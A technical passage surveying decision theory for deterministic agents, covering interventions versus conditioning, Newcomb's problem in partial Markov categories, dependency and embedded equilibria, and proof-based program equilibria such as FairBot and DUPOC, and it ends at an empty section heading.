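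The query deletes the agent's program before computing any payoffs, so it gives the same function whichever program was in the box. The spurious proof about the original code is still valid, but it is about a mechanism that the changed model doesn't contain.

Intervention also solves the cosmic-ray problem, in which the agent goes right only when its circuits are damaged. The damage causes both the turn and the later harm. If we intervene on the turn, damage remains as unlikely as before, so the right path is worth almost 10 instead of −90.

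### What the solution takes for granted

Lorenz and Tull say that the causal framework takes the set of variables as given and doesn't explain how to find them, so someone has to supply the model. In the five-and-ten problem, the universe is a program that calls the agent's program. The arrow from A to U appears only after someone separates that call from the rest of the universe program and treats the rest as a function of the agent's output. Demski and Garrabrant made the same complaint about the reader's view from outside.

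Observation alone can't determine the missing function. If the agent always takes the five, every observation is a five with a payoff of 5. A mechanism that pays 10 for the ten fits these data, and so does one that pays 0. Lorenz and Tull note that when some values have probability zero, the joint distribution doesn't determine the mechanisms, and that the choice of mechanism can affect the result of an intervention. They therefore define a causal model by its mechanisms, not its probabilities. This avoids the 0/0 of conditioning, but only because the modeller has already specified what happens after the action the agent never takes.

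The action must also be a separate variable with its own mechanism. An intervention by definition leaves all other mechanisms unchanged, but it is a further assumption, which causal modellers call autonomy, that such a change is possible in the real system. This assumption is doubtful when other parts of the world run or inspect the program that sets the action. In the security guard example, intervening on the theft doesn't change the source code that the interviewer reads, so stealing looks profitable.

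The theory of abstraction in Lorenz and Tull's 2026 paper gives a more exact test of whether "the action" is a suitable variable. They compare a detailed model, such as one of a machine's circuits, with a simpler one that might contain only the action and the payoff. A map τ translates detailed states into simple ones. The simple model is a good abstraction if we get the same answer by

- intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result
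- translating first and then making the corresponding intervention in the simple model.

They extend the idea to counterfactuals.

Many changes to a machine's circuits could make it go right. In the cosmic-ray problem, the agent's payoff is 10 if the output is overwritten and −90 if the circuits are damaged. No single intervention in the simple model can match both. Lorenz and Tull allow detailed interventions that correspond to nothing in the simple model, so the modeller can leave out the damaging ones, but this means deciding which physical changes count as the agent choosing to go right.

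In the Troll Bridge problem, the outcome also depends on what the agent expects. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses without expecting to gain. Intervening on the crossing doesn't change the agent's expectation, so the bridge holds and crossing is worth 1 if the agent expected a gain, and the bridge explodes if it expected a loss. Either expectation is correct once the agent has it, so the agent can't use the intervention to determine which one to form. If the expectation is itself the result of the intervention calculation, the causes form a loop, and functional causal models are acyclic by definition.

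### Causal decision theory in a deterministic world

According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose an option that would have a good outcome if the agent chose it. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara explains why deterministic laws are a problem for the version that relies on counterfactuals. On the standard account, a different choice requires either broken laws or a different past, and several philosophers have used this to construct counterexamples.

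Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* presents one of them, closely following earlier work by Arif Ahmed. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are laws of nature without exceptions. An agent must either endorse D by raising a hand or deny it by not doing so. The agent thinks D is more likely true than false, and is certain that the choice has no causal influence on whether D is true, so surely the agent should endorse D.

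Now apply Lewis's small miracle, and suppose the aim is to say something true. If D is true and the agent had acted differently, an exception to the regularities would have occurred, so D would have been false. This gives the following results:

| Situation | Endorsing D | Denying D |
|---|---|---|
| D is true and the agent endorses it | correct | would have been correct |
| D is true and the agent denies it | would have been wrong | wrong |
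| D is false | wrong | correct |

Denying D is never worse than endorsing it, and is better if D is false. Under the theory, the agent should therefore deny D even though it believes D.

A causal model avoids this if the action doesn't affect the variable D. Intervening on the action then leaves D true or false as it was, and endorsing D is more likely to be correct. But when D is true, no possible world fits the changed model, because the action breaks the regularities and D's being true means that they have no exceptions.

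*Decision-making under determinism* addresses the similar problem of how an option can assign an outcome to a state that logically rules out taking that option. One suggestion is that the laws specify the results of interventions. They could entail both that the agent will lower a hand and what would follow if raising the hand replaced lowering it. This is close to the game theorist's view that k(D), where D is defection, has a value even if the player never defects.

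Other philosophers want to repair the theory of counterfactuals:

- *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* blames the standard account for making deterministic laws "modally fragile", because they would be different if anyone acted differently. It offers two remedies, adding impossible worlds to the theory or describing the decision problem with rigid designators, terms that refer to the same thing in every possible world.
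- Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, proposes an account on which neither the laws nor the initial state of the universe would have been different.
- Cian Dorr argues that the past in a deterministic world does depend counterfactually on the present. According to *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, combining this view with causal decision theory gives the recommendations that Ahmed favours, but Ahmed objects to its use of a dependence that isn't causal.

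Elga doubts that any repair of this kind can be enough. He argues that if a theory evaluates an option by supposing that the agent takes it, it cannot both endorse D and recommend taking both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put money in a closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would leave a second, open box behind. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because the money is already either in the closed box or not. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that causal decision theorists need not use counterfactual supposition with the same starting probabilities in both problems.

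### Impossible by law and impossible by logic

These disputes concern actions that are impossible only given the laws and the past. Philosophers disagree about whether to change the laws or the past, but either change gives a consistent world that determines what else happens.

*Strong Determinism* (2022) considers a stricter case, in which the laws determine even the initial state of the universe, so only one history is lawful. On the standard account, every counterfactual that supposes a different history is then trivially true. The paper discusses the option of letting causal variables take values that are metaphysically possible but occur in no lawful world. This departs from usual practice but still leaves a consistent alternative to describe.

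No such alternative exists for a program that returns 5. Changing its output would mean changing a fact of arithmetic, and arithmetic isn't divided into mechanisms that we can replace one at a time. If the program's last step adds 2 and 3, and we suppose that the sum is 10, we also have to decide whether 2 + 3 is 10 when the universe adds up the agent's money.

The intervention avoids this question because it changes the variable A without changing any arithmetic. After do(A = 10), the program would still return 5 if anyone ran it, as if someone had overwritten the output of a working machine. We can suppose this without contradiction, but the supposition is about the hardware, so it doesn't determine what would follow if the program itself returned 10.

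## Conditioning on the action: when a deviation is evidence

If we learn that a program itself returned "cooperate", we can expect its copies on other machines to cooperate too, but we learn nothing about those copies by overwriting the program's output with "cooperate". An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own action as evidence in the same way as the returned output. It chooses the action that would be the best news about the outcome, whether or not the action causes the outcome.

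In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives Row the function

k(x) = Σ_y u(x, y) P(Column plays y | Row plays x),

where u is Row's payoff. Row can still apply argmax to k. The difference from a unilateral deviation is that the probability of Column's move may now change with x. Suppose Column's move matches Row's with probability s, whichever move Row makes. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s, so cooperation is better if s is above 3/4.

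### Newcomb's problem and the missing constraint

*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) uses a version of Newcomb's problem with small sums. One box always contains $1. A second box contains $10 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would take both.

| | Predictor foresaw "both" | Predictor foresaw "only the second" |
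|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes both** | $1 | $11 |
| **Agent takes only the second** | $0 | $10 |

Intervening on the choice leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes gains a dollar whichever prediction was made. Conditioning on the choice means comparing only the two cases in which the prediction is right, where taking one box yields 10 dollars and taking both yields 1.

The story doesn't specify what makes the prediction equal the choice. A natural model has one process for the predictor and one for the agent, then adds the condition that their outputs agree. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, point out that a Markov category has no way to add such a condition. In a Markov category, discarding a process's output must be the same as discarding its input. A process that lets through only equal pairs breaks this rule, because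 whether it produces an output depends on the pair.

A modeller could avoid the constraint by drawing a diagram in which the prediction and the choice both copy the value of a single source, or one in which the prediction copies the choice. Both diagrams make the two values agree, but each adds a mechanism that isn't in the story. Intervening on the choice changes the prediction only in the second diagram.

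### Adding failure and comparison

The partial Markov categories of Di Lavore and colleagues drop the rule about discarding, so a process may fail. A finite process is still a table f(y | x), but the entries for each x may now add up to less than 1. The missing weight is the probability of failure. Joint distributions must still split into a marginal and a conditional.

To express constraints, they add a comparison process for each type of wire:

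μ(x | x₁, x₂) = 1 if x = x₁ = x₂, and 0 otherwise.

It takes two values and returns their common value if they are equal, and fails if they differ. One axiom says that copying a value and then comparing the copies does nothing. Another says that comparing two values and copying the result is the same as copying one value and comparing one of its copies with the other value. Categories with this extra structure are called discrete partial Markov categories.

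The perfect version of Newcomb's problem then looks like this:

```
predictor ──┐
            ├──[ = ]──●── choice
agent ──────┘         └──[ payoff ]── outcome
```

Once the comparison has succeeded, a single value is both the prediction and the choice. Observing a particular choice is also a comparison, between the choice wire and a constant.

### The calculation line by line

Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román also give a text notation for these diagrams. An arrow draws a value from a distribution, and an "observe" line deletes every case that violates a condition. The right-hand column below shows the remaining cases. For example, ½|both⟩ + ½|one⟩ gives weight ½ to taking both boxes and ½ to taking only the second box.

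```
prediction ← uniform{both, one}     ½|both⟩ + ½|one⟩

choice ← uniform{both, one}         ¼|both, both⟩ + ¼|both, one⟩
                                    + ¼|one, both⟩ + ¼|one, one⟩

observe(prediction = choice)        ¼|both, both⟩ + ¼|one, one⟩

outcome ← payoff                    ¼|both, both, $1⟩ + ¼|one, one, $10⟩
```

In each pair the prediction comes first. The third line removes half the total weight, and this is the step a Markov category forbids. From the last line, the calculation continues separately for each action:

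```
observe(choice = both)              ¼|both, both, $1⟩
return(outcome)                     ¼|$1⟩       rescaled:  1|$1⟩

observe(choice = one)               ¼|one, one, $10⟩
return(outcome)                     ¼|$10⟩      rescaled:  1|$10⟩
```

Normalisation divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. This gives k(both) = 1 and k(one) = 10, so argmax selects taking only the second box.

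If the predictor is right only 80 per cent of the time, taking both boxes is worth 3 dollars on average and taking one is worth 8. For accuracy r, the values are 11 − 10r and 10r, so taking one box is better when r is above 0.55. At r = 0.5 the prediction carries no information about the choice, and taking both is worth a dollar more, as it is under intervention.

Di Lavore and Román apply the method to the smoking-lesion problem, where evidence seems to mislead. A gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless and slightly pleasant. Evidential decision theory recommends abstaining because smoking is evidence of the gene, while causal decision theory recommends smoking. The diagram shows the assumption behind the evidential answer, that the desire correlates with the act. The cosmic-ray problem has the same structure, with damaged circuits in place of the gene.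 Di Lavore and Román leave a full comparison with causal interventions to later work.

### The deterministic agent has no second case

The agent in this calculation chose at random. Now replace it with a program that always takes only the second box:

```
prediction ← uniform{both, one}     ½|both⟩ + ½|one⟩
choice ← one                        ½|both, one⟩ + ½|one, one⟩
observe(prediction = choice)        ½|one, one⟩
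outcome ← payoff                    ½|one, one, $10⟩
```

Observing that the agent took one box deletes nothing, and rescaling gives k(one) = 10. Observing that it took both boxes deletes the only remaining case, so the total weight is zero and there is no distribution to normalise.

Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román define rescaling separately for this case. If the total weight v is positive, rescaling returns v together with the distribution divided by v. If v is zero, it returns a failure symbol. So k(both) is a failure symbol, which argmax can't compare with 10.

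Rescaling earlier doesn't help. The same paper proves that rescaling after every line doesn't change the final answer, so there is no need to track the lost weight. Here, rescaling turns ½|one, one, $10⟩ into 1|one, one, $10⟩, which still contains no case where the agent takes both.

The general theory of Di Lavore and colleagues leads to the same gap. They define a normalisation of f as any process n that gives back f when we run n and keep its output only as often as f succeeds. On an input where f always fails, n can output any distribution and still meet this condition. The theory likewise treats two conditionals as equal if they differ only on values that have probability zero. This is the right standard for prediction, because those values never come up, but an agent comparing its options needs the conditional at one of them.

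Assigning a conventional value to the failed calculation doesn't work either. Suppose it counts as a payoff of 0. The program that takes one box then calculates k(one) = 10 and k(both) = 0, and a program that always takes both calculates k(both) = 1 and k(one) = 0, so each ranks its own action higher. If we subtract 20 dollars from every actual payoff and keep the default at 0, each program ranks the action it doesn't take higher, though the subtraction shouldn't affect any decision.

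An agent can meet the same problem without being deterministic. Di Lavore and Román consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and find that evidential decision theory still recommends taking one box. But if the agent also conditions on having seen the 10 dollars, the expected utility of taking both boxes is undefined, because the predictor is perfect and the case where it foresaw one box and the agent took both has probability zero.

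### What the uniform prior was doing

In the original calculation, the agent was equally likely to take one box or both. Suppose instead that it takes both with probability q. After the constraint and the payoff step, the cases are

(q/2)|both, both, $1⟩ + ((1 − q)/2)|one, one, $10⟩.

For any q strictly between 0 and 1, conditioning gives 1 dollar for taking both and 10 dollars for taking one, because q cancels. The uniform prior therefore kept both actions in the model so that the modeller could condition on either one, and was not an estimate of what the agent would do. In effect, the modeller replaced the agent's program with an open choice, as a Do-query does, but the constraint still tied the prediction to the choice.

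One might define the missing value as the limit when q approaches 0, which here is 1 dollar. The trouble is that the limit depends on how the small probability enters the model. Suppose the predictor has read a program that takes one box. With probability ε, the agent's hand slips after the prediction and it takes both:

(1 − ε)|one, one⟩ + ε|one, both⟩.

Given that the agent took both, it gets 11 dollars. Now suppose that, with probability ε, someone installed a different program before the predictor read it:

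(1 − ε)|one, one⟩ + ε|both, both⟩.

Given that the agent took both, it now gets 1 dollar. Both models approach the same deterministic agent as ε shrinks, but k(both) stays at 11 in the first and at 1 in the second. The agent should take both boxes according to the first model and only one according to the second. The deterministic agent's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either limit.

### Dependency equilibria

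The same question arises in games when each player's move is evidence about the other's. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, introduced a kind of equilibrium for this case, aiming to show that cooperation can be rational in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

Let p be a joint probability distribution over the players' moves. Leaving aside moves of probability zero, p is a dependency equilibrium if no move a that a player might make has a lower conditional expected payoff than any alternative a′:

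Σ_b u(a, b) p(b | a) ≥ Σ_b u(a′, b) p(b | a′).

Spohn distinguishes this from Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, which also allows the players' moves to depend on each other. Aumann's condition is

Σ_b u(a, b) p(b | a) ≥ Σ_b u(a′, b) p(b | a).

The two equilibrium conditions differ only in the last factor. In a correlated equilibrium, a player who considers deviating from a to a′ still uses the probabilities of the other players' actions conditional on a, so the deviation is unilateral. In a dependency equilibrium, the player updates on the deviation and uses the probabilities conditional on a′.

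In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is better against either move, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. There are many dependency equilibria. One gives probability 3/8 to each of (C, C) and (D, D), and 1/8 to each of the other two profiles. The players' moves then match with probability 3/4. A player's expected payoff is 1.5 given either move, so neither player would prefer to learn that they had made the other move.

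A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' moves are independent. Then p(b | a) is the same for every a, so conditioning on a move gives the same result as deviating unilaterally. Sturmfels, describing joint work with Irem Portakal on the geometry of dependency equilibria, represents the joint probabilities as a tensor, or multi-dimensional table. Dependency equilibria satisfy linear constraints on conditional probabilities, and the Nash equilibria among them are the tensors of rank one, whose entries are products of one number per player.

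Moves of probability zero need separate treatment, since p(b | a′) is undefined for them. Spohn's definition approximates p by distributions that give every profile a positive probability, and compares the limits of the conditional payoffs. Take the profile in which both players certainly cooperate. Cooperation has the limit 2. The limit for defection depends on how quickly the other three probabilities shrink:

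| Probabilities of (D, D), (D, C) and (C, D) | Chance that Column defects if Row does | Row's payoff from defecting | Does cooperation pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε, ε², ε² | approaches 1 | 1 | yes |
| ε, ε, ε | 1/2 | 2 | yes, with a tie |
| ε², ε, ε | approaches 0 | 3 | no |

The definition requires only that some approximation passes, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is one too, because a player who cooperates by an independent mistake still expects the other to defect. Spohn identifies mutual cooperation as the Pareto-optimal dependency equilibrium of this game, meaning that no other dependency equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off. The theory permits the correlation that supports cooperation, but doesn't derive it from the game.

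It's also unclear why the moves should be correlated, since neither player can influence the other. Spohn answers with a "reflexive" decision theory, in which agents include their own present and future decision situations in their causal picture of the world. He applies it first to the toxin puzzle, in which someone earns a prize for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day, whether or not they drink it. He then uses it to justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem without appealing to mysterious causation, and extends the result to cooperation.

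*Dependency Equilibria*, a later manuscript submitted to *Theoretical Economics*, traces the correlation to a common cause that the players believe influences them both. It also raises the objection that decision and game models treat actions as exogenous, like interventions in causal modelling. A common cause can't correlate two moves that are set from outside. The objection looks weak for deterministic programs, because a program's move isn't exogenous. If two players run the same program on the same input, the program is a common cause of both moves.

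### Agents that predict their own actions

Spohn's players need conditional probabilities, which a learning agent might get from experience. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that, like joint AIXI, predict their own actions along with their observations. Each hypothesis λ is a complete "universe" containing the agent and its environment, and has a starting weight w(λ). The agent's overall prediction ρ is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

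After a history h, the agent updates on its own action a by Bayes' rule:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

An agent that cooperates thus gives more weight to universes in which it is a cooperator, and in those universes its copies may cooperate as well. Removing this update gives the causal alternative, in which the agent learns from its observations but not from its actions. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version partly because it allows new ways to reach cooperation. They also think it is closer to current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions.

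An embedded best response is a policy that maximises expected reward according to these conditional predictions. To find one, the agent ignores its forecast of its own action, ρ(a | h), and uses its forecast of what it would observe after each action. If ρ(a | h) is zero for some action, the forecast after that action is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ gives every possible history a positive probability. ρ can meet this requirement by including one universe in which everything happens at random.

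This keeps the denominator above zero, but the value of an unlikely action then comes entirely from the few universes in which the agent takes it. Consider one round of the prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, with three hypotheses: both cooperate, both defect, or both toss fair coins. Different starting weights give these results:

| Both cooperate | Both defect | Both toss coins | Value of C | Value of D | Best response |
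|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.005 | D |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.67 | 1.005 | C |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.995 | 2.00 | D |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.995 | 1.33 | C |

In the first row, the agent is almost certain that both copies will defect. If it cooperated, it would conclude that it was in the coin-tossing universe, where cooperation earns 1 on average. It therefore defects, as it expected. Moving one per cent of the weight to "both cooperate" raises the value of cooperation to 1.67, and the agent cooperates despite having been more than 98 per cent sure that it wouldn't. The last two rows show that an agent that is almost certain of mutual cooperation still defects if coin tossing is its only other hypothesis.

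### How strongly beliefs must be coupled

Meulemans and colleagues call beliefs "coupled" if the agent's policy carries information about its environment, which may include other agents. They write a universe as a policy π together with an environment ν, and measure the coupling by

log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν)) ].

They call this the degree of functional similarity, because they expect such coupling to arise when agents share an origin or have found similar solutions to similar problems. Its average over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment. If the degree of similarity is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent that keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world.

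They also argue that an agent should expect some coupling. A universe full of similar agents has a shorter description than one where every agent is different, so a prior that favours simple universes also favours similarity. They prove that the mutual information is always positive under the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes that shorter programs can generate.

The coupling between the players may be positive but still too weak to make cooperation the better choice. Suppose each player is equally likely to be a near-certain cooperator or a near-certain defector, and the two types match with probability s. Cooperation is better only if s is above about 3/4, which corresponds to about 0.19 bits of mutual information. The theorem guarantees that the coupling is above zero, but an agent whose beliefs contained only 0.1 bits of mutual information would still defect.

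Coupled beliefs also have some advantage in prediction. Meulemans and colleagues prove that coupled beliefs have an average prediction loss no higher than that of separate beliefs with the same marginal weights for policies and environments. However, the average uses the agent's own prior over universes, so the result supports coupling mainly for an agent that already finds that prior reasonable.

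### Subjective and shared equilibria

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about itself and how its behaviour correlates with others'. Its predictions must also match the probabilities that play generates. The approximate version, with a margin ε, allows the predictions to be slightly off. In the table of starting weights, the first and last rows nearly meet this condition, because the agents make accurate forecasts and then act as forecast. The copies in the first row defect, and those in the last row cooperate.

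An embedded equilibrium replaces each agent's private beliefs with the true environment and the other agents' true policies. It also requires all agents to evaluate counterfactuals by the same method. In a game played once, this reduces to a dependency distribution and a counterfactual measure. The dependency distribution describes how the moves that occur depend on one another. The counterfactual measure gives the probabilities of what the others would have done if an agent had made a move that never occurs.

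We can compare two counterfactual measures for what would have happened if one of the two copies had moved differently. Under the first, the other copy would also have made that different move. Under the second, the other copy's move would have stayed the same, as in a unilateral deviation.

| Moves played | The other copy would have matched the change | The other copy's move would have stayed the same |
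|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 2 instead of 1: equilibrium | 2 instead of 3: not an equilibrium |
| (D, D) | 1 instead of 2: not an equilibrium | 1 instead of 0: equilibrium |

The two columns differ only in their assumptions about moves that nobody makes, and that difference reverses the result in both rows. Embedded equilibrium therefore supports cooperation between copies only if copies already move together under the shared counterfactual measure.

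### What convergence guarantees

Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria in repeated games where all agents see each other's moves. Under further conditions, they also converge to approximate embedded equilibria. In a more general setting, where agents see only part of what happens and don't fully know the rewards, they converge to a correlated version of the subjective equilibrium. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier shown that ordinary Bayesian agents converge to approximate Nash equilibria in repeated games.

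These results assume a "grain of truth", meaning that there is a constant c > 0 such that ρ(h) ≥ c υ(h) for every history h, where υ is the true universe. Giving υ a positive starting weight is enough to satisfy this condition. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

The assumption is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains the agent. Changing the agent's prior changes its policy, and therefore the universe that the prior has to include. With several agents, the problem becomes circular. If one agent adds another's policy to its hypotheses, its own best response may change, and the other agent then has to add the new policy. Meulemans and colleagues construct classes of hypotheses that avoid this circularity, using either reflective oracles or a new predictor they introduce.

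Even with a grain of truth, the guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes, as does the one for joint AIXI. In the first row of the table of starting weights, the agent correctly forecasts that both copies will defect. Because it defects, it never tests its estimate that cooperation is worth 1. If cooperating would have meant that its copy cooperated too, the right value was 2. Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as acting as if their actions decide which universe they live in. When every hypothesis is a deterministic universe, conditioning on an action excludes all the universes in which the agent does something else, so the value of an action it never takes is an average over universes that are all false.

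An embedded agent computes its off-path values from its prior by Bayes' rule, without relying on spurious proofs or needing a payoff table from outside. But the result depends on the relative weights that the prior gives to hypotheses the agent considers almost certainly wrong. The Solomonoff prior sets these weights by program length, which depends on the choice of reference machine. For the shared equilibrium, the modeller has to supply the counterfactuals directly. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this by calling such solution concepts "common knowledge" rather than "objective", the term other authors use, because the concepts still need assumptions about how to evaluate counterfactuals.

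## Changing the program instead of the move

A program that returns C on some input can't also return D on it, but its author could have written a different program. One way to give a deterministic agent alternatives is therefore to compare programs instead of moves. The post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* calls this approach "policy-dependent source code". It objects to logical counterfactuals because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction, whereas a world in which somebody wrote different code is coherent.

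As Benson-Tilsen noted, comparing programs gives the right values in the five-and-ten problem, where the payoff depends only on the action. When programs can read each other, the payoff may also depend on the code.

### The program game

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a game on two levels. Two programs read each other's source code and then play an ordinary game, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Their designers play a higher-level game, in which each designer's move is to choose a program.

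Let Σ be the set of permitted programs, and write run(π ‖ ρ) for the move that π makes after reading ρ. The outcome map takes two programs to the moves they make against each other:

outcome(π₁, π₂) = (run(π₁ ‖ π₂), run(π₂ ‖ π₁)).

If the designers submit programs π₁ and π₂, designer i receives Uᵢ(π₁, π₂) = uᵢ(outcome(π₁, π₂)), where uᵢ is the payoff in the ordinary game. The pair is a program equilibrium if neither designer could get more by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this concept in 2004.

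The definition requires every program to halt against every other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions that a program that never halts could instead be counted as defecting. It also gives each program access to its own code, which programs could otherwise obtain by quining.

Σ includes the constant programs, which ignore what they read. Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, since no program earns more than 1 against one that always defects. In the same way, every Nash equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomisation) gives a program equilibrium in which both programs are constant.

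### Programs that recognise their copies

The oldest cooperative solution is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it through four works, from a 1984 paper by McAfee to one by Tennenholtz. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

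If both designers submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each designer gets 2. If Row's designer submits anything else, Column's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects. Row's designer then gets 1 if the new program defects or 0 if it cooperates. Neither designer can gain by deviating, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

Column's program stays the same during this check, but Column's move changes from C to D. Similarly, when a player deviates in a sequential game, a later player's strategy stays fixed but their reply can change. Here, Column replies to code instead of an observed move.

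Program equilibria can also depend on replies that never occur, like the empty threat in the market entry game, so the concept allows a very wide range of outcomes. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), the program equilibria of any game are its individually rational outcomes, which give each player at least the payoff they could still get if the others tried to minimize it. In the prisoner's dilemma that payoff is 1, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify.

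CliqueBot is also fragile. Barasz and colleagues point out that two CliqueBots written with different encodings would defect against each other. A designer could add a list of acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

### Programs that look for proofs

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible alternative called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

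It isn't obvious what two FairBots do, since each one's move depends on a proof about the other's. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". The proof that both cooperate, which builds on a result by Slepnev, goes as follows:

1. □B → A and □A → B, because each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
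2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
3. By step 1, both FairBots then cooperate, so "A and B" is true.
4. The system has now proved □(A and B) → (A and B), so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed. The argument does not require the two programs to have the same code, so it also covers FairBots written in different programming languages.

Two programs that simulate each other can run forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a remedy in which a program cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the resulting action. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates without simulating further, which ends the chain.

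Critch and colleagues use a version of FairBot that can finish its search. DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", looks only for proofs of at most k characters. When k is large enough, two copies cooperate and form a program equilibrium. A deviator could earn more than 2 only by defecting while DUPOC cooperated, which would require DUPOC to find a proof of a false statement.

CUPOD(k) reverses the rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. For large k, two copies defect against each other even though the rule seems more generous. The proof is the same Löbian argument with D in place of C.

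Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* settles the question by swapping C and D everywhere. The paper's formal system treats the two labels symmetrically, so the swap turns each proof into another proof of the same length. It also swaps DUPOC with CUPOD, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates for every value of k.

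The same paper shows that DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", defects against everyone when its search limit is large enough. This corrects a claim by Critch and colleagues, who had expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. A proof of the conditional would make DIMCID defect, which would make the "if" part false and the conditional true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. DIMCID makes the same mistake as the five-and-ten agent, because it uses logical implication to evaluate a move it won't make. DUPOC avoids this mistake because it checks only what its opponent does.

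These results are all theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation is about 159,000 lines long and is the first to cover programs with limited proof searches.

### The same substitution, one level up

To check a program equilibrium, we hold Column's program π₂ fixed and compute

k(π) = U₁(π, π₂)

for each program π that Row's designer could submit. This is the substitution from ordinary game theory, with programs as the moves. The table gives the results for large search limits.

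| Row's program | Payoff against CliqueBot | Payoff against DUPOC |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 |
| DUPOC | 1 | 2 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 2 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| CUPOD | 1 | 0 |
| DIMCID | 1 | 1 |

Argmax applies to these columns as to any other payoff function. Against DUPOC, it includes both DUPOC and "always cooperate". But DUPOC paired with "always cooperate" isn't an equilibrium, because the designer of DUPOC could switch to "always defect" and get 3.

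In a string diagram, the designers are two decisions in parallel, and their programs feed into a box that runs them:

```
Row's designer ─────┐
                    ├──[ run both ]──[ payoffs ]── results
Column's designer ──┘
```

The programs reason about each other only inside the "run both" box, which from outside is an ordinary function. The designers can therefore be in a Nash equilibrium of their own game while their programs play (C, C). *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* notes that (C, C) is not a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

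The designers are in Alexei's position, outside the programs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes this as the perspective of actual or hypothetical principals who design policies.

Some values of the function are hard to find. Suppose Row submits a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD, which it tries to recognise by a proof search with the same limit k as DUPOC's. Row's program cooperates with DUPOC, but nobody knows whether DUPOC can prove this within its limit. That depends on the length of the proof the formal system needs to show that it has no short contradictions. Row's designer gets 2 if DUPOC finds a proof and 0 if it doesn't. The payoff is still definite, because both programs halt and one could in principle run them to find it. Running a fixed program can't show the payoff of an action that the program never takes.

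The method also works for code that consists of numbers. In the model of Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, each player chooses a parameter θ between −B and B, and player i cooperates with probability

pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The coupling γ measures how strongly a player's behaviour responds to the other's parameter. With these payoffs, player 1's expected payoff is 1 − p₁ + 2p₂. If γ = 1, the two probabilities are always equal, so the expected payoff is 1 + p₁ and each player does best at θ = B. The equilibrium check holds the other player's parameter fixed, but the other player's behaviour still changes in response to the deviating player's parameter.

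Weaker coupling can initially move learners towards cooperation without making it stable. Todorov and colleagues derive a threshold above which players initially become more cooperative if they start near θ = 0 and adjust their parameters in whichever direction raises their own payoff. For these payoffs, the threshold is γ = 0.5. But when γ = 0.6 and B = 5, two players at θ = 5 each get about 2.00, and either could raise its own payoff to about 2.42 by moving alone to θ = −3.

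### Deviations that nobody can detect

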